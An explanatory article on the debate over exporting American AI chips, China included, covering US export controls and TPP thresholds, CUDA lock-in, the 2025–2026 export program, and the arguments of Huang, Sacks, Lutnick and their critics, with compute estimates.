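# The "American tech stack" argument for exporting AI chips, including to China

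## The AI stack, US chip controls and the 2025 export policy

The "American tech stack" argument supports exporting AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Proponents say the United States keeps its lead in AI by selling these chips widely, because foreign buyers then build on American technology and find it hard to switch. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia at the time, and David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, made the argument in 2025 for exports to both China and other countries.

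As of December 2026, US policy treats those two groups of buyers very differently. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies that will sell American AI abroad with government help. The same day, the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), filed a rule restricting Chinese firms' use of American chips in data centers outside China. Huang resigned that month, and Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments to China.

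### The layers of the stack

Engineers call an AI system a stack because each layer runs on the one below it. The American AI stack consists of the layers that US firms supply. Chips, such as Nvidia's H200, are at the bottom. The next layer is the software that runs them, such as Nvidia's CUDA platform. Data centers and cloud services, such as Microsoft's Azure, house the chips and rent out access to them. Models such as Anthropic's Claude run in those data centers. Applications are at the top, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, which lets a business set up AI agents for tasks like customer service.

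A buyer does not have to take every layer from the same country. A data center full of Nvidia chips can run a Chinese open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and use, so selling the chips does not guarantee that the buyer will use an American model. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), wrote in its *Noteworthy* (2025) that Chinese open-weight models were already ahead of American ones in both capability and usage.

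CUDA is the layer that matters most for the argument. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI, has thousands of small cores working at once, and CUDA gives programmers the tools to divide a calculation among them. It also includes libraries of routines that Nvidia's engineers have tuned to each generation of chip. Many AI developers never write CUDA code themselves and instead work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries.

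A firm switching to AMD or Huawei chips has to find or write substitutes for the routines its code relies on, then test and retune the result. The expense of switching keeps the firm dependent on its current supplier, which is known as lock-in. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared the top chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel year by year. They found that the hardware gap is narrowing, but too little to threaten Nvidia's position. They attribute much of that position to CUDA, whose libraries are more efficient and more widely supported than those of rival platforms. They did not measure the software, so their view of lock-in is an informed judgment, not an estimate of the cost of switching.

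Compute is the total computing power available to train and run AI models. In training, developers pass huge amounts of data through a model and adjust its parameters. Training a leading model takes thousands of linked chips weeks or months, so the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of each chip. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less work per request, but the requests keep coming, and an AI agent on a long task can generate a great many of them. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying matrices, so the same GPUs can do both. A country short of compute trains fewer and smaller models and can serve fewer users with them.

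### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a BIS license to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Taiwan. The controls still apply to them because the foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

The 2022 rule covered a chip that passed two thresholds together. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of speed that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

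TPP = 2 × MAC × b

Here MAC is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The factor of two counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so TPP is in effect operations per second times bit length. A chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length gives roughly the same TPP for both. Where the results differ, BIS uses the highest. It excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

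The China dispute centers on two Nvidia chips, the H200 and the H20. Nvidia rates the H200, a full-strength chip of its Hopper generation, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832. The H20, a less powerful version that Nvidia made for China, performs 296 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368. The H200 is about 6.7 times as powerful by this measure.

The H20's odd specification results from successive US export rules and Nvidia's redesigns to comply with them. After the 2022 rule barred Nvidia's A100 and H100 from China, the company sold the A800 and H800 there, which were nearly the same chips with slower links that put them under the data threshold. BIS closed that route in 2023. Its later thresholds also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that in the January 2025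 version, the lower band of controls begins at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for a chip with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20 falls below both limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and an area of roughly 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 2.9.

TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not how fast it can fetch data from memory, which often limits how fast it can run a model. The H20 kept fast memory, so it is more useful for inference than its TPP suggests.

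The US government blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, then reversed the decision. In December 2025 it agreed to allow H200 sales in return for a 25 percent fee. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that before the H200 decision, the best Nvidia chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the best one Nvidia could export. The decision cut that gap to 3.54 times, the same as under the original 2022 rule. Per dollar, the gap fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times, so a foreign buyer could get about twice as much TPP for the same money as before.

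The controls also applied to the physical chip and depended on the nationality of the company receiving it, so a firm in a restricted country could still rent computing power from a data center elsewhere. BIS moved to close this gap in November 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing from China and a few dozen other countries to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers:

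- Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 close allies, among them Japan, Britain and Germany. Companies there could go on buying chips with few restrictions.
- Tier 2 took in most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Buyers there faced a national ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s. Companies that met US security standards could buy beyond it.
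- Tier 3 consisted of countries under a US arms embargo, China and Russia among them, plus Macau. They remained shut out.

Chip makers objected to the rule, as did governments that had considered themselves American partners but were placed in Tier 2. In May 2025 the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that in the interim companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still counted as valid guidance.

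Dropping the Diffusion Rule removed the caps on chip exports to Tier 2 countries but left the older controls on China in place. Someone could support the decision because they think India or Saudi Arabia should be free to build on American chips, and still oppose sending any advanced chips to China. The White House took a similar position in writing two months later.

### The Action Plan and the executive order

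The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, makes the stack argument in the first recommendation of its chapter on diplomacy and security. It proposes exporting every layer of the stack, along with American technical standards, to any country "willing to join America's AI alliance." It says that failing to meet these countries' demand would be an "unforced error" because they would turn to America's rivals. The section's heading calls the intended customers "Allies and Partners." As the legal commentary *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) points out, nobody defined the alliance, so the Plan does not list its members.

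China's place in the policy is clearer, because the same chapter has a section on enforcing chip controls more strictly. The White House calls advanced compute essential to the economy and new military capabilities, and says "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" is a matter of national security. It recommends exploring location checks built into chips to confirm that they are not in countries of concern, and closer monitoring wherever the risk of diversion is high. It also recommends new controls on the components of chipmaking machines and pressure on allies that would otherwise sell China what American firms may not.

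The Plan does not recommend selling AI chips to China. The administration allowed H20 sales there to resume that same summer, but defenders of that decision cannot cite the Plan as support. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a critical essay on the policy shift, notes the mismatch between courting Chinese customers and the Plan's aim of keeping American innovations out of adversaries' hands.

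President Trump signed the accompanying order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), on July 23. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from groups of companies. Each group had to offer a "full-stack" package with five parts:

- hardware, meaning chips and servers together with storage, cloud services and networking
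- data pipelines and labeling systems
- AI models
- security measures for those models
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

Unlike the usual picture of the stack, the list has no separate entry for software like CUDA, which comes with the chips, and it adds data and security. Applicants also had to name their target countries, explain who would build, own and run the data centers, and say what federal support they wanted. The order doesn't list eligible countries, but it requires every proposal to comply with US export controls, so a package for China would need the same licenses as any other sale there. The selected groups get priority access to federal loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies.

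### What the export program has produced

By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, three times what it had expected, according to the news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The 33 groups named in November came from that round. The program is now called the American SI Exports Program because the administration has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

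*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will offer foreign governments and companies a menu of the packages. Sellers get help from US officials in dealing with foreign governments, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on Hyperforce, the company's own cloud architecture, on infrastructure in the United States. Informatica handles the data, the models come partly from Salesforce and partly from other developers, and customers use them through Agentforce. A foreign ministry that bought the package would be renting a service and might never receive a chip. From November 30, companies can also apply for help with a single deal without assembling a full stack.

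The largest concrete figure comes from a government-to-government agreement with Qatar. Its terms allow the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to the country, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

These results are weak evidence for judging the argument. The 78 applications and 33 selections show that American companies are keen to sell, which few people doubted, but not how many foreign buyers there are or how many would otherwise have chosen Huawei. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June, in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the program could become a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If so, the sales may be good business without having moved any country into the American camp.

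### Two arguments under one name

Huang and Sacks often argued for chip exports worldwide without distinguishing between buyers, which obscures that the argument needs different premises for different buyers.

The case for exporting to third countries depends on three assumptions: that a buyer refused American chips would get Chinese ones, that this choice is hard to undo, and that American chips will stay with the buyer. BIS doubts the third. In a November 2026 rule, it added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips sold there would end up elsewhere.

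Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warned in 2025 that foreign governments were already anxious about relying on American cloud providers and feared that Washington would use that reliance against them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and allied governments lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that smaller states should hedge, partly with open-weight models, but doubts that more than a handful could train leading models of their own. Lock-in is thus plausible for these countries, but the more visibly Washington uses it, the more reason they have to seek alternatives.

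Selling chips to China gives computing power to the rival that the policy is meant to outpace, a drawback that selling to a partner such as Qatar mostly does not have. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the hoped-for benefit in a 2025 television interview that Phenomenal World quotes, saying the United States would sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack." For the sales to benefit the United States on balance, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips must keep writing for CUDA when they would otherwise have moved to Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. The resulting delay to Huawei must also be worth more to the United States than the extra computing power is worth to China. And the Chinese government, which has wanted a domestic chip industry for years, must let its companies stay dependent on American technology.

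## The case for selling American AI chips abroad and to China

The case for exports starts from the way computing platforms grow. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang described a loop. The more machines a platform has in use, the more developers write for it, and the better its applications become. Better applications sell more machines, which bring in more developers. Huang credits this loop with Nvidia's success. He and other supporters of exports combine it with claims about money and rivals, which gives the case five premises:

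1. Developers build for the platform they use. They want their software to run on as many machines as possible, so they favor the platform with the most. Both forms of the argument need this premise.
2. Their work improves that platform and raises the cost of leaving it. Both forms need this as well.
3. Foreign sales fund American research. Nvidia can spend the revenue on its next generation of chips. This strengthens both forms, especially the one about China, a market Huang valued at about $50 billion a year, but either could stand without it.
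4. A buyer who can't get American chips buys from a rival and so funds it. Both forms need this. In third countries it holds only if Huawei has chips to spare for export, whereas in China Huawei only has to supply its home market.
5. The rival later sells abroad. Only the China form needs this. If Huawei never became a serious exporter, Nvidia would lose its Chinese revenue, but developers elsewhere would go on using American chips.

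Huang connects the two forms of the argument through the prospect of Chinese exports. He told Stratechery that if American companies stay out of China, a Chinese platform will develop there without competition and then spread as other countries adopt AI. His interviewer, Ben Thompson, suggested that Nvidia was halfway to what it wanted, since the Trump administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and backed large chip deals in the Gulf. Huang said Nvidia was 10 percent of the way there, and that access to China was the other 90 percent. Anyone who doubts that Huawei will export much would give access to China much less weight.

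The argument for selling chips to third countries also has supporters who don't sell chips. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, expects network effects to give American companies most of the world market if they establish themselves first. Its *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* cites Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, as a warning. In 2025 Transsion built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones. As a result, by the institute's count, over 40 percent of African smartphone users have a Chinese model as their default. The example shows how fast a default can spread, but Transsion was choosing models, and it isn't clear that more Nvidia chips in African data centers would have changed its choice.

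### Huang's statements in 2025

In May 2025, weeks after the US government had blocked the H20, Huang told reporters in Taipei that "all in all, the export control was a failure." Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, reports that Huang cited the fall in Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market from 95 percent when President Biden took office to 50 percent. Huang also said the controls had given Chinese chip firms energy and government support, and that Chinese researchers short of Nvidia chips would use domestic ones.

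The fall in Nvidia's market share supports the premise that buyers turn to a rival. It is weaker evidence that the controls failed, because they were meant to limit China's computing power, which market share does not measure. China could buy half its chips at home and still have far fewer than it wants.

Huang gave his best-known answer about the risk that American chips would help China's armed forces in July 2025, when Fareed Zakaria of CNN asked him about it shortly before the administration let H20 sales resume. Huang replied that Americans did not need to worry. He said the Chinese military could not rely on American technology because Washington might cut off the supply at any time, and that China already had enough computing power to build up its forces without Nvidia. He added that American technology could become the global standard only if American firms served developers everywhere,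 including China.

His point about reliance is sensible for a weapon that needs spare parts for twenty years. It is weaker for a laboratory training a model, because chips already delivered keep working after a ban. Chinese companies deciding whether to build on CUDA face the same risk of a cutoff, so the more that risk deters the military, the more it should deter them.

By October 2025 Nvidia was selling no AI chips in China, and Huang had shifted his emphasis from lost sales to lost developers. "We want the world to be built on American tech stack," he told reporters in Washington, according to AFP. He added that Nvidia had to be in China to win developers there, and that a policy that made America lose half of the world's AI developers would hurt America more than China.

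In nearly all his statements, Huang says either that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese or that half its AI developers are in China. The difference matters because an export ban does not take CUDA away from Chinese researchers at American labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where Huang told Stratechery many of them work.

### The 2026 interview and testimony

In March 2026 Huang said Nvidia's market share in China had reached zero. He compared the loss to America's decline in solar energy and rare earths, and said he wanted the American stack to cover 90 percent of the world (Tews 2026, *Nvidia as a Pillar of the American Tech Stack*).

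The following month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Huang about China for more than half an hour in an interview titled *Jensen Huang*. Patel asked whether Chinese labs with more American chips could build something like Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company had held back its public release. Huang answered that China already had enough computing power for that. He said its factories make older types of chip in huge volumes, and its engineers can use plentiful energy to link more of them together and make up for their lower efficiency. He also said China's 7-nanometer chips were about equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation and Huawei had just had a record year. If he is right, export controls mainly determine whose chips China uses and have little effect on what it can do with them.

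Huang then warned about open-source AI. Chinese labs publish more open models than anyone else, he said, and so far they have built them on Nvidia's hardware. If the controls push those labs to tune their models for Huawei instead, a leading free model downloaded by a company in India or the Middle East will run best on Chinese chips. The United States would be left with closed models on its own stack, while the open-source world "only runs on a foreign tech stack," an outcome he called horrible. By this argument, popular models increase demand for the chips they run best on, so a country that loses the model developers can later lose hardware customers who never dealt with China before.

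Patel objected that an open model can run on any maker's chips, and that Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware. Huang replied that moving a model to another maker's chips takes a lot of work, and that buyers in poorer countries will want hardware that works without it. A ministry with a few engineers will probably choose that hardware, whereas a leading lab has the resources to rewrite its code. Lock-in is therefore weakest for the large Chinese labs, whose loyalty Huang most wants to keep.

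They also disagreed about precedents. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without locking anyone in, and that Chinese rivals now dominate in both cars and phones. Huang said computing platforms are harder to leave than cars and cited the x86 and Arm processor designs, which have kept their software developers for decades.

Patel also asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's if China could do the same work without them. Huang said that buyers with no better choice take the only one they have. When Patel pressed him on the extra computing power, Huang conceded the point, saying "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He argued that the United States gains more from keeping Chinese developers on its platform. He rejected the comparison of chips to enriched uranium because China can make chips itself. He also proposed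 that American and Chinese researchers agree on what AI should not be used for.

Huang does not propose selling China everything. He told Patel that the United States should have the best chips first and the most of them, including Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation. He kept that position in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his December 3 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia had reinstated him as chief executive on November 23, after eleven days away. He told the senators that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, that open models help American researchers innovate, and that national security comes first. He also said that Washington sets the policy and Nvidia's job is to follow it.

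### Sacks and Krishnan on market share

Sacks, a technology investor, judged the race with China much as he would a contest between software platforms. In a June 2025 speech that the news site MeriTalk covered, he said the United States had to innovate faster than China, build the most computing infrastructure and assemble the largest ecosystem of partners. He said the United States would have won if American technology made up about 80 percent of global compute in five years.

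At that point he was arguing for sales to third countries. He said in the same speech that advanced chips should not go to America's adversaries and that he wanted a large gap in compute between the United States and China. But when the administration let H20 sales resume in July, he defended the decision as a way to keep Huawei from using a captive home market to grow. In an X thread later that month, Sacks (2025) again described exports as being for America's friends, who he said had been driven toward China by earlier restrictions.

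Selling chips to China puts two of Sacks's aims in conflict. When a Chinese company installs an Nvidia chip instead of a Huawei one, America's share of global compute rises, but if the Nvidia chip is better, America's lead over China also shrinks.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, who worked under Sacks, put it more bluntly: "the metric is market share." Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that he suggested measuring that share in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, though data on Chinese usage would be hard to get. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports that he said the same week that he wanted the world to use American models as well as American chips.

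What counts as success depends on the measure. A Saudi data center running DeepSeek on Nvidia chips is an American win by Sacks's test, but for Krishnan it would be half a win at most. Huang told Patel that a Chinese model running best on American hardware is good news. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he also defended American companies' freedom to use Chinese models, against the wishes of OpenAI and Anthropic.

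Krishnan supported selling chips to China, saying it would take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued at the same event that the chips would help China improve its models.

Sacks left his White House post in March 2026, and Reuters reported that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In June, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported Sacks's warning that overregulation could cause America to lose its lead, which he put at six to nine months. The warning fits his earlier complaints about export restrictions, but the estimate does not clearly help the case for selling to China, because extra Chinese computing power matters more with a lead that short than it would if the United States were years ahead.

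### Lutnick's "addicted" version

Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave his version of the argument on CNBC in July 2025, as the H20 was returning to the Chinese market. He said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to the American stack, and that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chip (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). In remarks quoted by Quartz, he argued that because China can build its own chips, American companies should stay one step ahead of what it can build and keep China buying American chips.

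Lutnick speaks openly of making Chinese customers dependent on American technology, and he sees export controls as part of how to do it. The government holds back the best chips and licenses one just good enough to beat Huawei's. Huang also wants America to get the best chips first, but he considers the controls a failure. He wants Nvidia to compete for Chinese customers on quality, and talks of winning developers who prefer CUDA.

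Lutnick's approach is also harder to carry out. Officials have to predict how good Huawei's next chip will be and how many Huawei can make. If they set the limit too low, Chinese firms have no reason to buy American chips, and if they set it too high, those firms can buy more computing power than necessary. The limit also has to rise whenever Huawei improves. The administration's move from the H20 to the much faster H200 within five months fits that pattern, though it may have had other reasons.

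Lutnick still promotes the stack abroad. In Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026), he calls its worldwide success an "incredibly important part of my portfolio."

### Nvidia's commercial interest

Huang is arguing for his own company's sales. He told Stratechery that the H20 ban had forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion of inventory and give up $15 billion in sales. He also has unusual access to the government he is trying to persuade. Trump appointed him to the council that Sacks co-chairs (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). When Nvidia's board reinstated him in November, it said it had received input from senior levels of the US government (Pensalwar, 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*).

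Huang's interest in selling chips does not make his argument wrong. Whether developers stay with CUDA does not depend on his motives, and few people are better placed to know why they stay or leave. His opponents have interests too. Anthropic, which supports the controls, competes with Chinese labs. Huang's interest is a reason for caution where his word is the only evidence, as when Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped and he answered "millions" without giving a source.

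Nvidia's interest also differs from the country's. The company keeps most of the revenue from an H200 sold in China, even after the government's 25 percent fee, but it bears little of the harm if the buyer uses the chip to catch up with an American lab.

### ITIF's case for H200 sales

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reached much the same conclusion as Huang after the administration agreed to allow H200 sales. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* argues that American bans protect Chinese chipmakers from competition. It notes that soon after Washington cleared the H20, the Chinese government told its firms to stop buying Nvidia products. To ITIF, this suggests that the American ban had been giving China what it wanted.

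ITIF also thinks the H200 would add little to China's capabilities. The chip belongs to a generation that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and has since replaced. China already has about a quarter of the world's data center capacity, compared with 44 percent for the United States. After a construction boom, it has more capacity than it can use. ITIF accepts that Huawei's Ascend 910C is inferior to Nvidia's chips, but thinks chip-by-chip comparisons understate the competition, because Huawei sells large systems such as one that links 384 Ascend chips to compete with a 72-chip Nvidia system.

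ITIF gives a technical reason for the lock-in Huang describes. Huawei's chips use their own platform, CANN, whose native framework is Huawei's MindSpore, while CUDA directly supports PyTorch and the other frameworks most developers know. Moving between the two platforms causes costly delays, so ITIF thinks developers who have switched to Huawei may not come back. The United States therefore has limited time to keep developers from switching.

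Some of these points are in tension. If China has spare capacity, it is unclear why its companies want the H200 so badly, unless the spare chips are the wrong kind or are held by others. Beijing's order to stop buying Nvidia products is evidence that it welcomed the American ban, but also that it can override the preferences of the developers ITIF hopes to keep "on the hook."

ITIF's main disagreement with the administration is over the 25 percent fee on H200 sales. If the purpose of the sales is to move money from Huawei to American chipmakers and into their research, the fee takes away part of the benefit while China is spending tens of billions more on its own chip industry. Axios made a similar point about the government's earlier demand for a share of Nvidia's China revenue. ITIF would drop the fee and use trade negotiations to press Beijing to let Chinese companies buy American chips.

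## The case against selling AI chips to China

Most opponents of the sales also want American technology to spread, but they doubt that selling chips to China does much to spread it. They also think the computing power China gains matters more than the customers Nvidia keeps. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz set out much of this case in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (May 2025) and has returned to it several times. Researchers at Washington think tanks have supplied most of the numbers.

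### Chips without American models

When Sacks celebrated the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, Mowshowitz replied by accusing supporters of exports of confusing the sale of American chips with the use of American AI. He cares mainly about the use of American AI, and thinks chip sales do little to promote it because a buyer can run any model on its chips.

Mowshowitz put this more sharply in December 2025, after Trump approved H200 sales to China, writing, "There is no stack." Supporters of exports pictured a contest between two bundles, such as Nvidia chips with OpenAI models against Huawei chips with DeepSeek models. Mowshowitz argued that no Chinese company would buy H200s to run ChatGPT or Claude. It would use them to train better Chinese models. He granted that designing a chip and a model around each other has some benefit, but said engineers can, and often do, move a finished model to another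 maker's chips with a modest loss of efficiency.

Huang's best answer, which he gave to Patel, is that if Chinese labs tune their open models for Nvidia hardware, users in India or the Middle East will want that hardware too. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, replied that a Chinese model on an American chip is no longer an American stack. He added that a model tuned for Huawei's chips could still run faster on Nvidia's, if Nvidia's are better by enough to make up for the poor fit. Huang's answer therefore holds only where tuning affects performance more than the difference in hardware does. Even then, Nvidia gains while OpenAI and Google face a stronger competitor.

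Mowshowitz sees more sense in selling whole systems to third countries. A company like Microsoft can offer Saudi Arabia a data center that is ready to build, which makes the sale easier. But he considers Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates unreliable allies with close ties to China. He also thinks they are small markets compared with the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and that Washington was driving those better customers away with tariffs. He expected Gulf governments to use their new data centers to extract concessions, and some of the chips to be diverted to China, as he believed was already happening through Malaysia.

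The case for the Gulf is that it has money and electricity to spare, while American data centers have trouble getting power. Mowshowitz would rather fix permitting and power supply in the United States. BIS came to share his concern about Malaysia, one of the countries it added to its license requirements in November 2026. The administration has acted against his view on the Gulf, as its agreement with Qatar shows.

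### How strongly CUDA holds its users

Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares AI chips to generators. Unlike a utility company, which can raise its prices or cut off the power, a generator's maker has no control over how the owner uses it. The owner can also replace it with another brand or run the two side by side. The essay accepts that CUDA ties developers to Nvidia to some degree, but argues that this is not enough to stop a determined country from switching.

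Its main evidence is that American labs have moved away from Nvidia. Google DeepMind made its early breakthroughs on Nvidia chips and now trains its Gemini models on Google's own tensor processing units (TPUs). Anthropic also started on Nvidia and has moved most of its work to TPUs and to Trainium, a chip designed by Amazon. In 2026 Anthropic said it trains and runs Claude on all three. Both companies moved without government pressure, so Chinese labs, which Beijing is pushing to switch, can presumably do the same.

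When Patel raised these examples, Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend." He said that Google and Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic when it could not have raised the money elsewhere, and that Anthropic had used their chips in return. Nvidia was not in a position to invest at the time, which Huang regrets. He attributed all the growth in TPUs and Trainium to Anthropic, but Google also uses TPUs itself. Patel noted that OpenAI has deals with AMD and is designing its own chip. Huang replied that OpenAI still relies overwhelmingly on Nvidia.

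A better reply is that very few companies have the engineers to do what Google and Anthropic did. Google designs chips and has written software for them for years. Even well-staffed labs get help from Nvidia. Huang said its engineers often make a lab's software run two or three times as fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the labs building the leading models still use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Many of the other users wrote their software for CUDA and have no team to rewrite it. However, the likely Chinese buyers of H200s include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have far more engineers than a typical Nvidia customer.

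Switching away from Nvidia is also getting easier. Mowshowitz predicted in May 2025 that AI would make it easier to move software between chips. The Next Web has since reported that a startup called Infinity used AI coding agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip firm D-Matrix in about ten hours. Rebuilding that software does not move the millions of lines of code that Nvidia's customers have already written, and Amazon once described CUDA in its own documents as a major obstacle to the use of Amazon's chips. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, recall that they once gave AMD no chance of catching Nvidia, mostly because its software was broken, but six months later thought it had a real chance.

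Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, finds that better compatibility with PyTorch has made it easier to switch to Huawei's chips, but it leaves open whether Huawei can attract developers in the self-reinforcing way that CUDA did. On this evidence, lock-in probably slows Chinese companies down for a while. Huang's argument depends on lock-in lasting much longer, even though the Chinese government wants to end it. Mowshowitz expects Beijing to restrict Nvidia's sales as soon as they start to hurt Huawei, allowing only those that help China.

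### How much computing power the sales would add

Sacks counts American chips wherever they are, but his critics care about who uses them. Mowshowitz argues that Washington limits China's chipmaking to limit China's computing power. If the United States sells China chips to hold back Huawei, China gets that computing power immediately, which defeats the purpose of the limits.

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, tried to quantify the loss in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which compares the computing power each country would get from AI chips made in 2026. The table shows the US total as a multiple of China's.

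| | US labs calculate in 8 bits | US labs fully exploit 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 exports, mildest scenario | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited H200 exports, most severe scenario | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The columns differ because Nvidia's Blackwell chips, unlike the H200, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise. The scenarios differ mainly in how much China buys. IFP assumes that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwell chips, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies, and that they would also smuggle in some Blackwells. Its summary gives the lowest ratio as 1.2, but the main text gives 1.3.

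These ratios cover only one year's chips, so they don't mean that the United States has 21 times China's computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. That is about three to one, although the gap in computing power is wider. IFP's baseline also leaves out chips smuggled into China, so the lead the controls preserve in practice is smaller than 21 to 1.

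Some Democratic senators claimed that selling the H200 would "squander America's primary advantage." ITIF objects that the H200 is not America's best chip. IFP answers that buyers can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, so performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip. In 8-bit training, the H200 delivers about 70 percent of the top Blackwell chip's performance per dollar. After accounting for networking and energy, IFP estimates that a Chinese lab could match an American training cluster by spending about 50 percent more.

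Nvidia advertises a much bigger difference, with Blackwell running models 30 times as fast as the H200. IFP divides that figure by 2 because Nvidia tested Blackwell in 4 bits and the H200 in 8, by 3.5 because it tested the H200s with poor links between them, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. That leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times. The adjustment for links is the least certain, since it assumes that Chinese engineers could connect H200s in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. Experts told IFP that without such groups, the advantage would be 2.5 to 5 times for a typical large model.

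In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), makes a similar case. He supposes that Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. Those chips would provide about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces that year, well below China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. He compares their computing power with that of the chips Huawei could make, using TPP, the speed measure in the export rules.

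An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so three million of them total about 47.5 billion. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, has about 80 percent of the H200's TPP, or roughly 12,700. In McGuire's high estimate, Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, which gives at most 25.4 billion. The real total would be lower because half of those chips would be a newer Ascend model with a lower TPP. Even using the 25.4 billion figure, the H200s would nearly triple the computing power China adds that year. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, McGuire estimates that they would at least triple it.

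McGuire's figure of three million chips is a supposition, and the rule BIS issued in January 2026 allows far fewer. It caps sales to China at half of what the industry sells in the United States, or about 890,000 chips according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. If all of them were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 14.1 billion. That is a little over half of Huawei's output in McGuire's high estimate and more than all of it in his middle estimate, in which Huawei makes a million chips. Sales up to the cap would therefore still give China a large gain in computing power.

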